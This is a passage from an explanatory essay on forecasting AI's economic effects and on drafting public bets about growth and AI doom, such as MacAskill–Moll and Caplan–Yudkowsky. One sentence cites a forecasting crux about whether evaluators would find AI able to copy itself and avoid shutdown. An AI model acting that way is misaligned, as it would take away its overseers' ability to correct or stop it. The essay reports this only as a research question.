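The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if change will be fast, divided by the chance of seeing it if change will be slow. Suppose a forecaster gives fast change a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster thinks AI has a 60% chance of being involved in at least 5% of American work by the start of 2028 if change is fast, and a 20% chance if it is slow, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If AI does reach that level by then, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 3, which makes them 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

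If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or a half, and the forecaster should lower the probability to 11%. People often forget this step, but if an indicator's appearance would raise a forecast, its absence must lower it.

The same evidence can change people's probabilities by very different amounts, even if they all update on it correctly, because they start from different odds. A likelihood ratio of 3 triples anyone's odds, which takes the believer from 21% to 44% but the sceptic only from 0.75% to 2.2%. Someone who starts with the 3% from economic history, part of which came from the rule of succession, ends up at 8.5%.

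The forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Two independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 20% probability to 69%. If the indicators share a cause, as many benchmark results do, the forecaster has to ask how surprising the second would be to someone who already knew about the first.

### Finding questions the two sides answer differently

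In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from April and May 2023 on the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) before 2100. The method also applies to forecasts of growth.

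Eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, talking and proposing cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The arguments contributed little even to that small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because attention to AI risk had grown after GPT-4 came out.

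One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many capabilities were weaker cruxes. Both groups already thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would beat people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and there may be little evidence about that by 2030.

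A more recent attempt had a similar problem. In July 2025 some of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors spent two days at a CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, sets out what they agreed on. Both sides thought AI could reach the top of most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. These are poor indicators, because neither result would favour one side.

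They also agreed that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The 2026 proofs have already proved the second prediction wrong, at least in mathematics. Both sides made that mistake, so it isn't evidence for either.

The *AI 2027* group has since moved its forecasts earlier, so they now conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's. In November 2025, the three members who signed the statement had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. A year later, the group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to keep running into a shortage of real-world data, and people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

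*Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) compares two paths. On the slow one, AI improves step by step through 2035 but struggles with anything that isn't a neatly packaged problem. On the fast one, AI speeds up its own research and learns continuously from its work, and AGI could arrive by 2028. In *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI timelines?*, Newman defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet.

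The table combines these arguments with the growth scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. Some entries are the forecasters' own predictions, and others follow from their reasoning.

| Indicator | If change is gradual | If change is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's rate of progress in 2027, without a surge in computing | Stays near twice the old rate or falls back | Rises again |
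| Coding at the leading AI company in mid-2028 | AI does most of it, but the company still needs its engineers | The company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI |
| Work without clear instructions or automatic checks, by 2028 | AI remains far behind its benchmark results | The gap mostly closes |
| Learning on the job, by 2028 | AI gains little from its earlier tasks | AI improves at a job as a new employee would |
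| Share of American work done with AI, start of 2028 | 2% to 4% | 7% to 8% |

The first three rows mostly test the capability factor. A sceptic who thinks even very capable AI would barely affect growth could be wrong on all three and still raise their probability only from 0.75% towards 5%. The last row is the only one that directly measures use across the economy, so it matters most to anyone whose doubts are about growth.

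This indicator is also the easiest to misread. The 5.7% that the Forecasting Research Institute used to check its panel's forecast for 2025 is above the substantial scenario's level for 2028, so it clearly measures something different from the estimates by Korinek and colleagues. Anyone using this indicator has to choose one measure now and use the same method in 2028.

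## Drafting a bet that both sides can accept

Two people who disagree about a question can bet on it, but they first have to agree on exactly what the question is. A bet needs the event, threshold, data source and deadline that any checkable forecast needs, plus odds, stakes and rules for disputes. The growth bet between William MacAskill and Benjamin Moll covers nearly all of this, and most of its clauses are there because somebody saw a way to win or lose for the wrong reason.

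### What has to happen

The bet is on a rise in American output per person, whatever causes it. MacAskill and Moll disagree about AI, but if the bet required AI to have caused the growth, they would end up arguing about the cause, which national statistics couldn't settle. Leaving out the cause is safe only if nothing else is likely to produce such a rise. At a threshold of 15%, the main other cause would be a war economy like that of 1941–43, and MacAskill would win the bet if that happened.

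The threshold applies to growth within about a year. If output per person rose by 10% in every year from 2027 to 2033, it would nearly double, which would be far outside peacetime experience, but Moll would still win. A bettor who cares more about how rich the country becomes than about its fastest year should define the threshold as a multiple of today's output per person.

A recovery from a recession could also look like explosive growth. In the spring of 2021, American output was about 12% higher than a year earlier, mainly because the pandemic had closed much of the economy in 2020, but it was only a percent or two above its previous peak. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* therefore compares each quarter's output with the highest quarterly output recorded at least a year earlier.

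Comparing output per person with its previous peak protects Moll but makes the bet harder for MacAskill to win. Suppose AI causes mass layoffs that shrink output per person by 5%, and output per person then grows by 18% in a year. It ends up only 12% above the old peak, so MacAskill doesn't win.

Another clause limits the population count to human beings. If statisticians ever counted 100 million AI workers alongside about 340 million Americans, a 40% rise in output would appear as only 8% per "person". That may sound far-fetched, but including the clause has no downside, and without it MacAskill could be right about the economy and still lose on a definition. During the negotiations, Moll posted the peak rule on X and MacAskill posted the humans-only rule there, and each rule protects the person who posted it.

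The bet specifies the Bureau of Economic Analysis's quarterly series for real output per person as its data source. "GDP growth" alone would have left open whether to adjust for inflation and population, and whether to use quarters or calendar years.

The deadline is the last quarter of 2033, but the bureau won't publish its first estimate for that quarter until early 2034, so the terms give both dates. Small differences in a deadline can decide a bet. The economist Bryan Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won because Britain left on 31 January 2020.

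### Odds, stakes and inflation

MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. If *p* is the probability of the growth, their expected gains are:

MacAskill: $40,000 × *p* − $10,000 × (1 − *p*) = $50,000 × (*p* − 0.2)

Moll: $10,000 × (1 − *p*) − $40,000 × *p* = $50,000 × (0.2 − *p*)

You can't infer either man's probability from the terms. If MacAskill's is 30% and Moll's is 10%, each expects to gain $5,000, so both can reasonably accept the bet even though they can't both be right.

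With these probabilities, both men would expect to gain from any break-even point between 10% and 30%, and 20% divides the expected gain equally. The total expected gain shrinks as their probabilities get closer. If they were 21% and 19%, each man would expect to gain only $500, which is hardly worth the time spent drafting the bet.

The estimate suggested earlier was a 10% chance of such a jump in output if AI can do most cognitive work. Someone who accepts that estimate should take Moll's side, because MacAskill needs a 20% chance to break even, and the chance would be only 10% even if they were certain that such AI would exist by 2030.

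Three other people joined the bet. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on fast growth, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against them. The terms split the $300,000 total into three separate bets, each between two people, so nobody has to cover someone else's debt.

Inflation could change the value of the stakes over more than seven years. At 3% a year, $40,000 paid in 2033 would buy what about $32,500 buys now. The terms fix all amounts in August 2026 dollars and adjust them with the consumer price index. This preserves the stakes' purchasing power, but it doesn't account for a dollar mattering less to people who have become much richer.

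If MacAskill wins, Moll gives the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other risks to humanity's survival. The other four would receive cash.

### Settling early, and settling disputes

The fast-growth side wins as soon as any official release shows a qualifying quarter. If that happens in 2030, the bet ends then. The other side can't win before 2034, because a single year of very fast growth could still come at the end.

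The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes three estimates for each quarter, roughly one, two and three months after the quarter ends, and may revise the figures again years later. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third estimate and use that. Otherwise, they settle the bet immediately. Later revisions can't reopen a settled bet.

Revisions can still favour MacAskill. A revision can't undo his win once the bet has settled, but a large enough upward revision to an earlier quarter could apparently give him one at any time before the end. This probably won't matter, since an economy growing at ordinary rates is a long way from 15%, though it would matter much more if the threshold were 3%.

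The disputes clause is the weakest. If the bureau abandons the series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter decides, but the bettors haven't chosen one yet and would have to agree on one in the middle of a dispute. Naming an arbiter and a substitute now would be safer.

Nobody has put any money aside. Under its terms, the bet is an honour commitment backed by reputation, which is reasonable for people with public careers but riskier for strangers. The terms also don't cover the death of a participant, whereas Caplan's bet with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett ends if either man dies.

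### deBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. He listed 17 conditions and said he would lose if any of them failed. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces them all. They cover jobs, growth, prices, company profits, office work and inequality, and most would still hold after enormous changes.

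Traders on Manifold also priced each condition separately. The table shows six of those prices from April 2026, taken from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

| Condition | Chance that it holds |
| --- | --- |
| No single occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over all three | 78% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by no more than 45% | 85% |
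| Real output is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| The median real wage in computing jobs is down by no more than 60% | 92% |

If deBoer's 17 conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, his chance of winning would be 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. Multiplying the actual market prices of the 17 conditions gives only 8%. Yet in February traders put his chance of winning at 61%.

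The difference arises because the conditions would tend to fail together. An economic collapse that pushed unemployment above 18% would probably also break the conditions on output, wages and share prices.

The effect can be large, as with the five-step project described earlier. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the next three years are calm, in which case each condition has a 99% chance of holding, and a 25% chance of an upheaval, in which case each has a 63% chance. Each condition then has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all 17 hold is about 0.75 × 0.99¹⁷, or 63%.

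Correlation can't raise the total above the chance of the least likely condition. If no occupational category has a 71% chance of holding, deBoer can't have more than a 71% chance of winning, even if all the other conditions are certain. (The 61% and the 71% are from different months, so they may not match exactly.)

That condition is also the vaguest, because deBoer didn't say whether he meant the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 22 major job groups or its more than 800 detailed occupations. Suppose each category independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs by 2029. The chance that at least one does is about 2% with 22 categories and 55% with 800.

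One commenter on Manifold suggested that existing AI could already shrink the number of jobs for interpreters and translators this much. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, warned deBoer not to risk losing because some tiny category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. He otherwise gave deBoer about a 60% chance. A forum user, in *zeshen's Shortform*, sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. Setting a minimum starting size for each category, such as a million jobs, would have solved the problem.

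Many of the other conditions are so wide that they hardly test anything. In reply to Kling, deBoer said it was hard to choose thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't cross. Unemployment had reached about 15% in 2020 because of the pandemic, so he set the limit at 18%.

His caution makes sense for someone who loses if any condition fails. But in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, in which output grows by more than 15% in a year, unemployment reaches only 11.9% at the start of 2030, almost a year after deBoer's date. He could easily win his bet even if the economy were on its way to becoming one that almost everybody would call transformed.

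The single date causes another problem because figures on inequality often appear a year or more late. Researchers' estimates of the share of wealth held by the top 0.1% also differ, and the conditions don't specify whose estimate to use or which year's figure will count.

### Alexander's answer

Alexander didn't accept the 2029 date. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he replied that his median for AGI was more like the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few years more. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

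deBoer saw this as a retreat, according to TBPN Digest, which reported on 18 February that the two had not settled on a bet. He thinks people who warn about AI make extravagant claims and then choose longer dates when somebody asks them to bet. That complaint would be fair against someone who had predicted an upheaval by 2029. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had just said that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months, so he would have been a better person to challenge.

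The odds Alexander later published on Astral Codex Ten support his refusal. For AI to be doing half of knowledge work by February 2029, AGI would have to arrive very soon and the diffusion gap would have to last only a year or so. On his figures, the chance of both happening is well below 10%. Accepting the bet at even odds would have made sense only if the chance of at least one condition failing, for whatever reason, was above 50%.

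His counter-offer of "the same bet" over ten years would be much easier to win. Output would pass deBoer's upper limit of 35% with average growth of only 3.1% a year. Productivity would pass the 20% threshold with growth of 1.9% a year, which is only slightly faster than usual. Many small occupations could also lose half their jobs in a decade for reasons unrelated to AI. Anyone who moves a deadline also has to change the thresholds for total growth, or the bet will no longer be about radical change.

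### Other ways to write the bet

Holden Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically, but he isn't sure whether the result will be good or bad. His bet with Caplan therefore pays him in either case. As Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, in any year up to the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his probability of winning is 1/6, or about 17%.

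Output has to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, so Karnofsky can win this bet through steady fast growth, without any single explosive year. A collapse also counts in his favor, even if it comes from a war or pandemic unrelated to AI.

Caplan is the judge, although he is one of the bettors. He doesn't have to follow official figures. If AI systems were building things in space that no country's statistics included, he would count them. Karnofsky also wins if Caplan thinks it merely *plausible* that output crossed a threshold. Official data are easier to check, but they might fail in the kind of world Karnofsky expects. This works only if Karnofsky trusts Caplan, and Caplan has publicly promised to deserve that trust. If either of them dies, nobody pays, but a substitute judge still names a winner.

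Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders solves the measurement problem differently. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043. Energy use is a physical quantity, so it can show an enormous expansion of industry even if economists disagree about how to value the products.

According to Bet On It, Sanders would pay the future value of $4,000 invested in the S&P 500 in July 2023 if he lost, and Barnett would pay the future value of $1,000 if he lost. Caplan set the stakes the same way in a smaller bet with Barnett, because a fixed $2,000 would be trivial if Barnett turned out to be right.

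Using an index fund also changes the odds in dollar terms. Suppose the fund grows to three times its 2023 value in an ordinary economy and ten times in an explosive one. Barnett would pay $3,000 if he lost and receive $40,000 if he won, so his break-even probability would be about 7% instead of 20%. If explosive growth instead lowered share prices, as it could if interest rates rose sharply, his break-even probability would rise above 20%.

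Bets on more ordinary growth settle sooner. Erik Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon that American productivity outside farming will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that this growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. In early 2026 Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by a friend who co-founded a company with him.

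The bet is about a ten-year average, so one good year helps him only a little. If growth averaged 1.5% in the first six years, for example, it would have to average about 2.3% in the last four for him to win. A win also wouldn't show that generative AI caused the growth. The same post quotes another of his colleagues, Daniel Rock, who thinks the AI whose effects now appear in the figures is mostly the machine learning of the 2010s.

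Barnett was on the slow side of an earlier bet, about what AI would be able to do. He and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would happen before 2030. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists them:

- more than 80% on every subject in the MMLU knowledge test
- more than 90% on the MATH competition problems
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test
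- a gold medal in the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest based on the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run that used more than 10³⁰ operations or hardware worth $1 billion
- a robot that washes dishes and puts them away without breaking any, at close to human speed
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two of these were enough for them to lose. AI passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025, so on an ordinary reading they have lost, more than three years before the deadline. They could still argue that the Grand Challenge had stricter rules than the olympiad. In September 2024, traders already gave them only a 1.9% chance of winning. Most of the seemingly varied list covered computer-based skills that improved together, so they could lose even if robotics progressed slowly.

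A sceptical bet can also miss the event it was meant to capture. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus describe a bet at 5:1 against a crash by the end of 2026. A crash means at least two of three things happen: OpenAI's revenue in 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion. Requiring two out of three stops one odd result from deciding the bet. But AI companies' revenue has grown so much that neither of the first two can now happen, so Remmelt, who bet on a crash, will lose $5,000 even though AI shares fell sharply this autumn. A bet on a fall in share prices should use share prices as its measure.

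### Bets that apply only if something else happens

In a conditional bet, nobody pays unless a stated event happens first. This lets two people bet on one part of their disagreement.

Anna and Ben, the invented forecasters from the start, show why this is useful. Their total probabilities of transformation are nearly equal, so a plain bet on it would give them almost nothing to gain. But Anna gives capable AI a 60% chance and transformation a 10% chance of following, while Ben has those two figures the other way round. They could therefore make two bets:

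1. Anna bets that capable AI will arrive by 2030, at a break-even probability of 35%.
2. Ben bets that transformation will follow by 2033, also at 35%, and they cancel this bet if capable AI doesn't arrive.

With total stakes of $100 on each bet, Anna and Ben each expect to gain $25 on the first. They also each expect to gain $25 on the second if it goes ahead. Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, so his expected gain today is $2.50, while Anna's is $15. The chance that the condition is met affects how much each expects to gain, but not which side of the second bet each should take.

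Real forecasters also disagree about this second part. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater gives explosive growth a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of today's tasks, while the other gives it 10% to 20%. Arguing about when that automation will happen wouldn't show which of them is right about growth. Both would have good reason to accept a bet on explosive growth at 40% that applies only if the automation happens.

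The condition needs the same care as the outcome. It should have its own deadline and its own source, and it shouldn't already contain the outcome. "AI does half of all work" is a poor condition for a bet on growth, because it assumes most of the adoption that sceptics doubt. A usable version might say:

1. The bet applies only if, by the end of 2030, most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agree that AI meets their definition of AGI.
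2. The fast-growth side wins if American output per person, measured as in the MacAskill–Moll bet, reaches 15% above its earlier peak within five years of that vote.
3. If the panel stops meeting before the end of 2030, a named arbiter decides whether the condition has been met.

With a void clause, by contrast, the bet applies unless a specified event happens. One forum user who wanted to bet on fast progress by 2030 proposed cancelling the bet if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. The user didn't expect a slowdown but didn't want to bet against one.

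Somebody asked whether OpenAI had already triggered the clause by testing GPT-4 for months before its release, and the user wasn't sure. The same question would arise about Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model. A better clause would refer to a law or treaty that bans training above a stated size for at least a year, because otherwise the losing side could always find some laboratory that had delayed a release or a training run.

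The MacAskill–Moll bet has no such clause, so MacAskill loses if governments stop AI development. Including one could decide whether a forecaster should accept a bet. The believer described earlier gave transformation a 21% chance if there is no slowdown and 14.6% overall. If those estimates applied to the event in the growth bet, the believer should refuse the bet at 20% but accept it at the same odds if a slowdown would cancel it.

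### What a bet reveals about belief

The economist Alex Tabarrok is known for saying that a bet is a tax on bullshit. He writes in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* that neither side of the MacAskill–Moll bet is bullshitting and that he would side with Moll.

Accepting a bet shows only that someone's probability is above or below some limit. If MacAskill cares only about the expected payout, his probability is above 20%, but it could be 21% or 90%. Barnett and Besiroglu asked for odds of 3:1 in their favour, which presumably means they would win $3 for every $1 they risked. They could have made the offer while thinking they would probably lose, as long as they thought their chance of winning was above 25%.

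Most people also dislike risking a large part of their savings. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. A person with $100,000 should take Moll's side of the $10,000 against $40,000 bet only if they put the probability of explosive growth below about 16%, and MacAskill's side only if they put it above 24%. Someone who puts it at 18% should refuse both. A person with $1 million should refuse both only if their estimate is between 19.6% and 20.4%. We can therefore infer little from the size of a stake unless we know how rich the bettor is, and Ho's $200,000 doesn't prove that he is more confident than Moll.

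Some people bet against what they expect. An investor who expects fast AI progress and has most of their savings in chip companies might bet on slow progress to reduce their losses if they are wrong. Alexander's *Open Thread 423* announced MNX, an exchange for traders who want to hedge in this way, with contracts on benchmark progress and the price of computing. A large bet on slow progress there could therefore come from someone who expects fast progress.

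Reputation can matter more than the money. With the probabilities assumed earlier, Moll's expected gain is $5,000 over more than seven years, or less than $700 a year. A professor who bets publicly gets attention now and can point to the result later if he wins. The chance to do so gives him a reason to be careful, but the attention may also attract people who enjoy being known for a bold opinion.

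The people who accept a public bet are rarely typical, because an offer at 20% attracts those who disagree with it most and have money to spare, while people whose own estimate is close to 20% ignore it. The odds in a bet between two people are therefore much weaker evidence of how likely the event is than a market price, which many traders can correct.

An offer that nobody accepts is even harder to learn from. Possible opponents may agree with the forecast, doubt that they would get paid, or dislike one of the clauses. Some will also wonder whether their winnings would be useful to them in the world they are predicting. Alexander's refusal mostly shows that he and deBoer had different dates in mind. A refusal is more informative if the person also rejects better odds and a later deadline, or won't name any terms they would accept. MacAskill answered Moll's first proposal with his own terms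 on the same day, and they changed the wording at least twice before they agreed.

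## Betting when one side could not enjoy its winnings

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone gains nothing from a bet that pays out afterwards. Someone who expects AI to make everybody enormously rich has a milder version of this problem, because another $10,000 would hardly matter to them by then. Both would be risking useful money on an ordinary bet for winnings of little or no value to them.

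The usual solution is a prepaid bet. The sceptic pays at the start so that the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted catastrophe. If the world survives past an agreed date, the pessimist repays the money with a premium. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, calls this kind of betting easy. The payments are simple, but it is harder to infer anyone's beliefs from them or to ensure that the pessimist repays.

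### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation since 2017, unless uncontrolled AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if a catastrophe has killed almost everyone else.

Doubling his money in 13 years gives Caplan a real return of about 5.5% a year. Human extinction caused by AI is usually called "doom" in these bets, and the chance of doom at which he breaks even depends on what he could have earned elsewhere.

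| Real return available elsewhere | What $100 would grow to by 2030 | Caplan's break-even chance of doom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 5.5% | $200 | 0% |

If Caplan can earn a safe 2% elsewhere, he should accept the bet only if he thinks doom is less than 35% likely. He finds the worry fanciful, but the same terms would also be acceptable to someone who put the chance at 30%. By his own account, he is mainly betting that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds have yielded far less than that ever since.

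The bet is even weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs. In a comment under Caplan's announcement, he wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He wanted to exploit both streaks by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds.

### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made larger bets of this kind. In 2024 he thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom if it arrived. Vasco Grilo, who put the risk of human extinction at about 1 in 10 million a year, offered him a prepaid bet.

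Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The payment is due in January 2028, for a real return of about 21% a year.

Grilo expected to earn 5% a year on shares, so he needed to get back about €12,000, or 60% of the debt, to break even. He expected to get 90%. He thought extinction was so unlikely that nearly all of the missing 10% must have been the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay.

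*Legal template for conditional gift deed* (bruce, 2025) describes a second deal, which Colbourn made in March 2025. The forum user bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised to pay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each instalment only if more than a billion people are alive when it falls due. This condition makes more sense than Caplan's, since few people would collect debts after a disaster that killed seven-eighths of humanity. However, a nuclear war or pandemic that killed that many people would also cancel the debt.

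In 2026 Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. He considers this a much better deal than his first, because he would double his money in under four years. He adds that someone worried about AI should think Caplan's chances of winning have got worse since 2017, because AI has improved faster than most people expected.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Repayment, before inflation | Real return a year | Sceptic's break-even chance of doom, if safe investments earn 2% |
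| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 46% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $7,500 | About 20% | 30% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | At least 19% | 46% |

(The 30% assumes that doom would come before either instalment.)

These percentages also assume that the pessimist always repays if the world survives. The full condition for the sceptic to break even is:

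(1 − chance of doom) × (1 − chance of default) × repayment = payment × (1 + *r*)^years

Here *r* is the real return available elsewhere. With Grilo's 5% return and a 10% chance of default, he breaks even at a 34% chance of doom instead of the 46% in the table. Readers can't work out even this upper limit on Grilo's estimate of doom without knowing how likely he thinks Colbourn is to default.

Colbourn's side is also hard to interpret. If he cared only about the money and valued it equally in 2024 and 2028, he would have to think doom at least 50% likely to accept Grilo's terms. But he thinks that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028. Someone who believed that could sensibly take his side while thinking doom almost impossible. He also wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the risk. One commenter objected that people who accept poor odds for publicity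 make bets in general a worse guide to what people believe.

### The loan objection

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was about a 50% chance that by 2030 it would be too late to change how AI turned out. He wanted to bet on this but decided that an ordinary low-interest loan was better than a prepaid bet.

Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed Caplan's $100 from a bank at a real rate of 4%. He would owe $166 in 2030 instead of the $200 he owes Caplan. Either way, he gets $100 up front and repays nothing if the world ends. The bank loan is therefore better for him however likely he thinks doom is, though that estimate still affects whether he should borrow at all. The economist Scott Sumner made a similar point in a comment on Caplan's announcement, asking whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended.

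Some of Kokotajlo's own bets had cheaper terms. In one he received $1,000 and agreed to repay $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Almost any personal loan would cost more than that 10% premium over several years. Even someone who thought AGI impossible could have accepted those terms, so his acceptance is poor evidence of what he believed. Kokotajlo later wrote that such bets weren't rational for him and that he made them to prove he was serious.

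Caplan turns the loan objection against the pessimists, saying he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, although anyone who took the view seriously obviously would. Kokotajlo has done a little of this, by not paying off his family's student loans and by financing a car he could have bought outright. If enough people borrowed this way, real interest rates would rise, as Chow and colleagues argue. But Caplan's "obviously" is too strong. Someone who gives doom a 30% chance still expects a 70% chance of having to repay the debt, and many people who fear extinction would rather try to prevent it than spend more on themselves.

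Grilo replies to the objection by saying that people should borrow from banks until another loan would cost as much as the bet, and then accept the bet as well. This is correct if the bet is worth taking at all, and it matters most to people whom banks turn away. Colbourn had substantial investments but no stable income, so banks wouldn't lend to him. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, though the rate could rise. Over the length of Grilo's bet, a debt of €10,000 would grow to about €14,200 at 10% and €16,700 at 15%, both well below €20,000 plus inflation. On cost alone, the critics who told Colbourn he had made a bad bet were right.

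### Saving up to repay

A related objection is that a pessimist who sets aside the money to repay the bet loses whether or not the world ends. To be sure of having $200 in 2030, Yudkowsky could have set aside $155 in 2017 at a real return of 2%, but he would have received only $100 from Caplan. If the world ended, he would never get to spend the $155, and if it didn't, the money would go to Caplan. Either way, he would have been $55 better off refusing the bet.

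A pessimist therefore gains only by repaying out of future income or savings they would have kept anyway. Colbourn has such savings. He gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting another five years and planned to hold about half of his investments for longer than that. He expected those investments to more than double if the world survived. A riskier portfolio makes his side of the bet more attractive, but it also makes repayment less certain, since the investments could do badly.

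### Making sure the pessimist repays

A commenter on the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet pointed out that Yudkowsky's beliefs made him a credit risk, because the more sincerely someone expects the world to end, the less reason they have to keep money for afterwards. Ted Sanders, who later bet against Matthew Barnett on explosive growth, thought interest rates and the end of the world mattered less than whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

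Colbourn was willing to go up to $250,000, and several people offered to take the other side, one of them for a six-figure sum. In 2024 he said that guaranteeing his payment was proving difficult, and he had considered several ways to do it:

- Reputation. This was his preference, because he valued his good name more than the stakes, but he couldn't expect strangers to rely on it.
- His house. He offered to draw up a contract with the house as collateral, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce it.
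- Escrow. A third party would hold the money, but both sides would have to trust that party, and Colbourn couldn't use the money in the meantime.
- A smart contract. A program would hold his cryptocurrency and pay out automatically, but he would have to lock up far more than he owed in case prices fell.

The last two protect the sceptic by locking up the pessimist's money, which brings back the problem of saving up to repay. A house avoids that problem because the owner can live in it or rent it out until the deadline. If lawyers could make the contract enforceable, property would be the best of these forms of security.

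The promise in the deal with bruce is a conditional gift deed, which may be easier to enforce than a wager, though bruce warns that this is not guaranteed. The two instalments also help, because if the first had been missed in July 2026, bruce would have known 18 months ahead that the second was at risk.

Paying charities removes some of the temptation to cheat. Colbourn never received Grilo's €10,000, and Grilo says an altruistic motive made him more confident of repayment. But someone who believed that PauseAI could still prevent a catastrophe in 2028 might have an altruistic reason to default. Grilo thought this unlikely, because he expected the world to look about as risky then as it did in 2024.

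Bettors can also bring in a lender. For another of Kokotajlo's bets, a third person agreed to lend him the amount he stood to win at the start. If Kokotajlo won, his opponent would repay the lender. Otherwise, Kokotajlo would repay the loan with interest in 2030. This gave him money while it was still useful, without his opponent having to trust him with it. Kokotajlo still thought the arrangement amounted to a loan at a higher rate than he could have got elsewhere.

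### Stakes other than money

Kokotajlo said in 2020 that he needed knowledge and help more than money, so he looked for other things to bet. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), he suggested three trades with people who expected AGI later than he did:

1. He pays them now, and they promise to admit publicly that he was right, and give him a platform, if they later come round to his view.
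2. He pays them for a recorded two-hour conversation about their forecasts and the right to a second one later.
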